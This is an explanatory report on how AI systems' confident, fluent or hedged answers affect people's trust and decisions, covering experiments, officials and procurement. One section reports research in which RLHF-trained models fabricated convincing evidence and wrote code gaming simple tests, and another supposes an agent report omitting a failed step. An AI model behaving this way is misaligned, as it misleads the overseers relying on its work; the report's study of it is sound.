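If people accept advice to save effort, one remedy is to make them think before accepting it, which designers call cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's. Others had to wait for its suggestion or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

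Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy hard thinking, and did least for those who were least inclined to check. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users of consumer software and people making routine decisions typically abandon systems that demand such effort. It also describes a larger experiment with 1,000 students at Beijing Normal University, in which a general willingness to think things through again strongly influenced how people treated ChatGPT's answers.

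Bad advice can still sway people who have already committed to an answer. The participants who rated headlines and health statements all gave their own rating before they saw the AI's verdict, and wrong verdicts still influenced them. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the verdict first, so they can't show whether committing first reduced its influence.

Cognitive forcing can also make people rely too little on AI if they stick with a wrong first answer. If it lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points and of right advice by 5, it would reduce mistakes overall only when the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would prevent one mistake per 100 cases and cause 4.5. It would then be worth using only if accepting wrong advice did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

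## What do fluent and confident answers do to judgement?

An answer's tone suggests how far to trust it, even when the answer comes with no explanation. An engineer who tells the board "I'm certain the software can read these forms" also indicates how much they would risk on being right, but a language model can produce the same sentence without risking anything.

### What confidence costs the speaker

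A person's confidence is useful evidence because mistakes have consequences for the speaker. An engineer who is confidently wrong may lose the contract or the client's trust, so a sensible one says "certain" only about things they have checked. Suppose an engineer sounds certain about 80% of their true claims and 20% of their false ones. A listener who was 60% sure of a claim should be 86% sure after hearing the engineer sound certain about it. Confidence is weaker evidence if the speaker won't face consequences for a mistake, like a salesperson who will have changed jobs before the software goes live.

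A language model loses nothing by sounding certain when it is wrong. Its maker may lose customers over wrong answers, but that affects the model's tone only if training links tone to accuracy. If a model sounds certain in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a listener who was 60% confident that an answer was right should become only 61% confident on hearing the model sound certain. Anyone who writes the model's instructions can also change its tone. For an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told three models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answers.

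People rely much more on answers that are worded confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and just as often when it began "I would answer it's", which mentions no degree of confidence. A model whose answers never mention their own reliability may therefore come across as fairly sure of everything.

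### Two ways to misjudge a set of answers

When people rate how likely each of a model's answers is to be right, their ratings can be too high or too low overall, which is poor calibration. They can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is poor discrimination.

To measure calibration error, researchers group the answers by the confidence people gave them. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

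calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

To measure discrimination, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer got the higher rating:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating / all pairs

AUC ("area under the curve") is 1 for someone who always rates right answers above wrong ones and 0.5 for someone who guesses, if ties count as half.

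Suppose two board members rate ten answers, of which six are right and four are wrong.

| | Rating of the 6 right answers | Rating of the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

Member B's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Member B greatly overestimates the system's accuracy but rates every correct answer above every mistake. Member A knows exactly how often the system is right but can't tell which answers to doubt. Member A's knowledge is more useful for the vote, which depends on how often the system will be wrong. A clerk with time to check only four of the ten answers would do better with Member B's ratings, because the four lowest-rated answers are the four mistakes.

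### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, which indicates to some extent how likely that answer is to be right. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between how likely people think a model's answers are to be right and the probabilities the model assigns to them.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge the accuracy of answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In their first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers to exam or trivia questions, with the models' default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. People's estimates matched the models' actual accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

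People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC, the chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, was about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the models' answers about it.

Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected 80% accuracy from experience with easier questions would look overconfident in this experiment without being wrong about everyday use. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities distinguished them much better on the same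 questions.

### Length, warmth and borrowed confidence

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the team varied the length of the answers as well as their wording. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version. A supplier could therefore make a chatbot seem more accurate by setting it to give longer answers.

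A friendly manner can also mislead. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could check its answers by searching the web or asking another AI system. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

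Having doubts doesn't always protect people from a chatbot's errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people worked with it. Participants who let more errors into their final work often copied whole passages. Some of them hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot about it, but accepted the error anyway. A board member who takes every doubt back to the supplier is in a similar position, because the reply comes from the source they doubted.

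Confidence can also spread from a system to its user. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. In another experiment, by Fernandes and colleagues, people with AI help scored about three points higher on logic problems but overestimated their scores by about four points. An official who uses a chatbot to prepare for a meeting may therefore arrive better informed but still overconfident. The executives' forecasting experiment in the next section is relevant to this possibility.

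### Matching the words to the model's own doubts

If confident wording misleads people because it doesn't match the model's probabilities, one remedy is to make it match. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from their second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both came closer to the models' own. Nobody used a system that worded its answers this way, so the result is a reason to build and test one.

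The matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. In every version of the exam experiments, they usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can act on the doubt. These participants had to pick an answer and had no better source to consult, but a board can ask for a trial or postpone the vote.

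The remedy also depends on how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUCs for this mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It estimates that a model would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would then see at most 37 right and about two wrong. That might suit a hospital pharmacist, but many other users would switch to a system that answers more questions.

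### Which hedges worked, and what they cost

A model can also express doubt in ordinary language. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of such hedges, in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up. Half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and with an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

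| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't the average of the other two. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy the most, by about nine points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People with no AI were still the most accurate, which isn't surprising because the AI was no more accurate than guessing.

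Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows that hedges also made people more likely to reject right answers, though the table seems to show no such effect. A first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by about eight points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by three or four when the answer was right. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 12 on right ones. First-person hedges may have done better overall because they made people more careful in general. On wrong answers without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two AI groups.

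Hedges placed at random would do harm on a more accurate system. If the AI were right 90% of the time, adding an impersonal hedge to 100 of its answers would lead people to reject 10 or 11 right answers and catch only one or two mistakes. Given these effects, an impersonal hedge would help only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time, and a first-person hedge only if it was right less than about 70% of the time. On an accurate system, hedges help only if they are mostly attached to wrong answers. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to leave them out.

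### Scores, labels and highlighted words

Newer tests have been less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly followed an AI's high-confidence recommendations more than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them.

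More detail about the model's uncertainty doesn't seem to help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw scores for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and the differences could be due to chance.

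The uncertainty information did change people's behaviour. Those who saw none agreed with the AI 67% of the time and opened the sources for 56% of answers. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73% of the time. Those who saw scores for each step opened the sources for 32% of answers and also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, although language models' scores are often too confident. A board that sees a detailed breakdown of a system's uncertainty could make the same mistake.

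The largest of these experiments suggests that people can tell little about an answer's accuracy from reading it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water the plant every day and to start the drug at five times the correct dose.

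Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources. Trust differed only slightly between these formats, and the differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The comparison averages high and low confidence ratings together, so it can't show whether people pay attention to a low one. In the team's eight interviews, people disagreed about what the ratings meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work.

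After the researchers revealed the truth, people trusted the chatbot far more if it had been right than if it had been wrong. An approval board seldom learns whether an answer was right before it votes.

### How training can reward persuasion

The way companies train language models may contribute to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. If raters can't spot the mistake in a convincing answer, they will reward it.

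Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. That rate would rise to 82% if the model were right 80% of the time, or if its accuracy stayed the same but its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 70% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally.

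In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward that imitated evaluators' judgements of arguments and another based on chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple ones.

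The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluators' judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
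| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although accuracy had barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them a little more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. On the passages, the trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Before training, the models had sometimes argued for answer A and then defended answer B, which made their errors easier to notice.

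Buyers who test software themselves can still be misled. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58%, but the way it was written made its error easy to find. If a supplier develops a product against the simple checks that buyers usually run, passing those checks will be weaker evidence that the rest of the product works.

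The size of these effects may be different in current systems. The models were small and are now old, and two easy tests are a poor measure of a program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. The training reward therefore caused the problem, which should matter less for tasks where a computer can check the answer.

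The calibration gap may partly have the same cause. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that approval training may produce overconfident explanations, since raters tend to prefer long and detailed ones. They also suggest that a model that has already given an answer may write whatever text best fits it. Better raters would reduce the first problem but might not affect the second. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a chatbot's mistakes when it was warm, which suggests that raters who favour a pleasant manner could cause a similar problem, though the experiment did not involve training.

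### What an agent's report leaves out

An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, usually finishes with a report on its own work. A manager who didn't watch the work may have little else to judge it by, so a step the report leaves out can matter as much as a mistake in the report.

Suppose the ministry asks an agent to compare fraud rates at twelve offices, and the file for one of them won't open. A fluent report on the other eleven might contain no false sentence and still give the minister a wrong national figure. Hedging and calibrated wording would not solve this, because they apply only to what the report includes. Like the receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, the minister may not think to ask what is missing. The ministry could guard against this by requiring a list of every file the agent was supposed to read and what happened to each one.

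### Persuading a person and winning an approval

The experiments on tone, length and hedging tested whether an answer could persuade individuals, but an approval board decides as a group. Someone who gives to charity after talking to a chatbot can decide alone and immediately, and no later test will show that the donation was a mistake. Board members have to convince one another, often while considering a rival bid, and may have to justify the decision to an auditor. They can also delay it until they have seen a trial. A chatbot that shifted one member's opinion might therefore not change the vote. However, the board is spending other people's money, and one member who becomes enthusiastic may persuade the others.

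These differences matter less for small purchases. A manager who can buy an AI subscription with a company card after chatting with the supplier's sales bot decides much as a donor does.

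## Are executives and officials misled in the same way as lay participants?

Most participants in the experiments on jargon, explanations and confident answers were members of the public. Few researchers have tested people in the kinds of jobs that carry authority over AI systems. Fewer still have given these people and lay people the same task, which is the only direct way to compare the two groups.

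Executives and officials could do better or worse than lay participants. Many have sat through a lot of sales pitches and may have learned to discount them. But they are short of time and used to being right in their own field. Expertise protected people from being swayed by superfluous neuroscience only within their own field.

### Executives forecast a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of recent share prices for the AI chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half then asked ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed Nvidia with their peers. Everyone then made a new forecast. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers picked Nvidia because its shares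 had risen so much.

The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average and became more confident, but their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers lowered their forecasts by about $2 on average, and their accuracy improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's air of authority and detailed answers made people overconfident, while peers made each other more cautious.

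They measured confidence indirectly, counting a forecast as more confident if it included decimal places. But an executive who copies an exact figure from a chatbot may not feel any surer of it.

The comparison also mixes two effects, because one group used ChatGPT and the other talked to colleagues instead. Suppose both groups start with an average error of $20, which rises to $23 in the group that uses ChatGPT and falls to $18 in the group that talks. If executives who thought again on their own would have ended at $21, ChatGPT accounts for only $2 of the $5 gap between the groups, and discussion accounts for the other $3. The experiment had no group that thought again alone, and none that used ChatGPT and then discussed its answers, as a board probably would.

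Whether optimism counts as a mistake depends on what Nvidia's share price did next. Suppose the shares trade at $120, the ChatGPT group predicts $130 on average and the peer group predicts $122. The ChatGPT group's average is closer only if the price ends above $126. One piece of good news could therefore have reversed the result on accuracy. Recruiting more executives would not have helped much, because they would all have forecast the same company's price. A better test would use many companies, including some whose shares had been falling.

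The finding that executives became more optimistic after using ChatGPT is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the later share price. It fits the experiments in which lay people with AI help overestimated their own performance. However, the executives used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might give a range or warn that nobody can reliably predict a share price a month ahead. They were also judging a company, not an AI system. An official who asks a chatbot about a supplier before a vote is in a similar position, but nobody has tested whether officials become more optimistic too.

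### Civil servants and stereotypes

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from three experiments in the Netherlands that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. They tested for automation bias (deferring to a machine despite evidence against its advice) and selective adherence (following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype).

The researchers began with 605 members of the public, who saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups were about equally likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias, though both groups may have given the prediction too much weight.

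In a similar task with another 904 people, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

Finally, the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. Taken alone, this result suggests that officials are less easily misled than the public.

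However, the civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority's algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Some may also have given the answers they thought a civil servant ought to give. Because the researchers tested the public and the civil servants at different times, they can't separate the effect of working in government from the effect of the scandal. If the scandal was the cause, the protection may fade as people forget it, and may not exist in countries that had no such scandal.

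The scandal also shows the limits of a survey result, because Dutch officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm for years while working under targets and deadlines that surveys don't reproduce.

### Police officers who already had an opinion

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. Adding an explanation had no effect on their trust.

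Officers who follow the software only when it agrees with them are protected from its bad advice, but they also lose the benefit of its good advice. Suppose an officer is right in 70 of 100 cases, the software is right in 80, and their mistakes are independent. The software will then be right in 24 of the 30 cases the officer gets wrong, and wrong in 14 of the 70 the officer gets right. An officer who follows it only when it agrees will get 70 cases right, the same as without it, while one who always follows it will get 80.

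The officer will also feel surer after the software agrees. That is justified if the two make mistakes independently, because they are right in 56 of the 62 cases (90%) in which they agree. But if the software learned from records of whom officers had stopped on similar hunches, it will tend to repeat the officers' mistakes. Its agreement then adds little evidence, like that of Goldman's disciple, who would agree with the expert whether the expert was right or wrong.

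In the idea-screening experiment, explanations did make evaluators follow AI advice more often. The police officers may have responded differently because they have trained intuitions about police work, whereas few people can have strong intuitions about whether an unfamiliar health project will succeed. If so, a board that has never bought AI would behave more like the evaluators, and one with a firm view about the supplier more like the police.

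### What legislators clicked on

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the largest experiment on office holders and AI, which measured legislators' attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. The messages offered a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and they emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

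The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked on a link, and who registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received only the background information. Expert information increased engagement about as much as the stories did. Legislators were equally interested in economic and ethical messages, whatever their party.

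This experiment combines real office holders, random assignment and a real setting, which almost no other study in the field does. Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as persuasive, but clicks can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A legislator might click on a story to check it. The 30% is also a relative increase. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators in the comparison group had engaged, 130 would have done so after receiving a story, and 870 would still have ignored it. Some of the clicks probably came from staff.

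Nothing suggests that the stories misled anyone. Robert Williams really was arrested, and legislators who read about his case learned that facial recognition can fail in a way that matters. But they couldn't learn from one case how often it fails. The result suggests that a legislator is as likely to start with a case as with a fact sheet, so the choice of case may influence which problems a legislature looks at.

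Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Legislators in states with no AI laws were also more likely to engage than those in states with some, so a lobbyist might find the most willing audience among legislators with little experience of the subject.

Legislators may also fail to notice that AI wrote what they are reading. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner as evidence that legislators largely can't tell machine-written messages from human ones. Kreps and Kriner sent state legislators letters that appeared to come from constituents. A language model had written some of the letters, and legislators replied to these at nearly the same rate as to the human-written ones. This is suggestive, but an office might recognise a machine-written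 letter and still answer it out of courtesy or caution.

### Knowing little about AI

Decision makers who can't test an AI system often know little about AI in general. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies to show that consumers who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it.

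People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something they associated with people, such as writing a poem. They did not think it was more capable or more ethical than others did. People who know that a language model builds a poem from patterns in existing text may admire the result but are less surprised by it. The link between knowing less about AI and being more willing to use it was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotional support. For tasks such as analysing test results, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

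The size of the link also depends on the tool. In the researchers' data on how often people had used five kinds of AI tool, literacy did not significantly predict use of text tools after adjusting for demographics, but less knowledgeable people used other tools more.

The studies concern consumers choosing tools for themselves, and nobody seems to have repeated them with ministers or directors. If the pattern holds for boards, members' ignorance of AI would increase the appeal of a chatbot that comforts bereaved claimants more than that of software that scores claims for fraud. A supplier could narrow this gap by having the fraud software explain its scores in warm, fluent prose. On the same assumption, teaching members how AI works would reduce their awe of it, but might also lead them to reject a useful chatbot they would otherwise have tried.

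### Giving up on a system after it errs

People can also be too reluctant to use AI. Tully and colleagues define algorithm aversion as a relative preference for a human decision maker over an algorithm, and note that it can lead companies to adopt too little AI.

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to be paid according to the accuracy of a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make predictions, including mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen that its mistakes were smaller than the person's.

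Abandoning a system after a mistake can be reasonable, but it depends on how many successes came with the mistake. Suppose a board is 70% confident that its fraud software is right on 90% of claims, and thinks that otherwise it is right on 70%. If the board hears only about one wrong claim, its odds become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.3) = 0.78

or a probability of about 44%. If it learns that the software got one claim wrong and nine right, the odds become

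(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.7⁹ × 0.3) = 7.5

or about 88%. The same mistake should make the board less confident in the software if it comes alone, and more confident if it comes with nine successes. Complaints and newspaper stories usually reach a minister without the nine successes.

Other experiments have found that people favour algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person, an effect they called algorithm appreciation. Participants had usually not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which helps explain why the result differs from Dietvorst's. Appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, because many trust their own judgement more than another adviser's.

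One of the few direct comparisons between professionals and the public comes from Logg and colleagues, who also gave forecasting questions to people who worked in US national security and made forecasts regularly. These professionals, who like the police officers had their own opinions to defend, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

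Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for ones that seemed objective, such as giving financial advice. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in experiments that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

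Both patterns could occur in the same ministry. At the demonstration, the board sees the fraud software succeed on six claims and has no estimates of its own for comparison, so it may overestimate the software and approve it too readily. A year later, the clerks have seen the software make hundreds of mistakes and trust their own judgement, so they may underestimate it and ignore it even when it is right.

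### A false report about a Chinese ship

Algorithm aversion can only protect people who know that an algorithm was involved. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US military personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was wrong and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI.

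*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write this up as a regular intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

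The analyst seems to have believed the chatbot, since the report presented the chatbot's conclusion as intelligence. It isn't clear whether the analyst checked the manifest or had any doubts. The analyst may also not have had an independent opinion about the cargo, unlike the police officers and forecasters who resisted advice in experiments.

The report's readers were in a different position from people deciding whether to trust a chatbot, because they saw what appeared to be a colleague's work. Officials discovered the AI's role only when they looked into the report just before the operation. A standard format used to be modest evidence of care, because an analyst had to do some work to fill it in. Suppose 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones once reached readers in the standard format. A reader who was 50% sure of a claim should have been 75% sure after seeing it in a report with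 that format. If AI can put any draft into the standard format, 90% of unsound reports may arrive that way too, and the format should then leave the reader at 50%.

The commanders' beliefs are harder to determine. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were in the air. But a commander who thought there was only a 20% chance of nuclear components on board might still send up planes, since they can turn back. They would need much stronger evidence to board the ship, because that could start a conflict with China.

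The operation was stopped because officials examined the intelligence behind the report. CNN's account does not explain why they did so. If the military always checks the underlying evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked, though very late. If one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

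The mistake in this case might have happened without AI. In 1993 human analysts made a similar one without a chatbot, when the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. To find out whether AI has made such errors more common, investigators would need to know how many reports analysts now write with AI, and how often reports written with and without it turn out to be false. They would also need to count the correct warnings that AI helped analysts find in time.

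Everything known about the incident comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. Other outlets' stories add little confirmation because they rely on CNN's report. The sources may have seen different parts of the operation, or may have heard about it from each other. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of how close the danger was. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built by the government.

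The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the account. A defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported AI failure. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination and that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

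An inspector general with access to the analyst's chat history could find out whether the chatbot's answers included any caveats about the cargo. If they did, the caveats were lost when the analyst used AI to write the report. If they didn't, the report's readers received the same unwarranted certainty as the analyst, in a more official form.

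## How do sales pitches shape what public bodies buy?

Governments buy most of their AI from private companies, often under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of whom worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones, so the findings may not apply to small towns.

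### From a need to a contract

Suppliers may influence officials before they decide what they need to buy. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives had considerable influence over what city employees believed AI could do, largely through "pitch-like demos". If the ministry that pays housing benefit first hears about fraud detection from a company that sells software for flagging claims, it may decide that it needs such software. A simple comparison with tax records might catch the same frauds, but the company has no reason to suggest it.

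The city then publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and asks suppliers questions. Officials may not know what to ask, and interviewees reported that suppliers often gave basic information only on request. When one city bought a chatbot, its team never considered that the chatbot might make things up, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the supplier.

Next, officials score the written proposals. In one city, ten employees each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications. They then met to compare scores and chose three suppliers to give live demonstrations. A company with a good product but a poor proposal would be eliminated before anyone had seen the product work.

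When bids are scored on many criteria, a well-written bid can beat one for a better product, even if every evaluator is careful. In a hypothetical case, a city uses five criteria, only one of which concerns how well the system works. Supplier A has the better product and scores six points more than Supplier B on that criterion. Supplier B has better writers and scores two points more on each of the other four. Supplier B wins by two points, although nobody on the committee thought its product was better.

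The live demonstration comes late in this process, after the committee has formed an opinion from the proposals. A polished demo might therefore have less influence, or it might decide between three suppliers with similar scores. The interviews can't show which, because the researchers did not compare scores before and after the demos.

After choosing a supplier, cities negotiated a contract. Some suppliers kept their systems behind a paywall until the city signed, so the demo might be the last thing officials saw before committing public money. Cities often did not renegotiate afterwards. Once the system began to cause harm, three interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Another contract turned out to entitle the city to only five support calls.

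Once a system is in use, a city can compare its performance with the sales pitch, but suppliers often provided no evaluation. One department had to invent its own measures to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, because the supplier offered neither results nor advice. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought that suppliers should do this monitoring. A city that leaves monitoring to the supplier will still judge the system by what the supplier chooses to report.

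### Purchases that skip most of the steps

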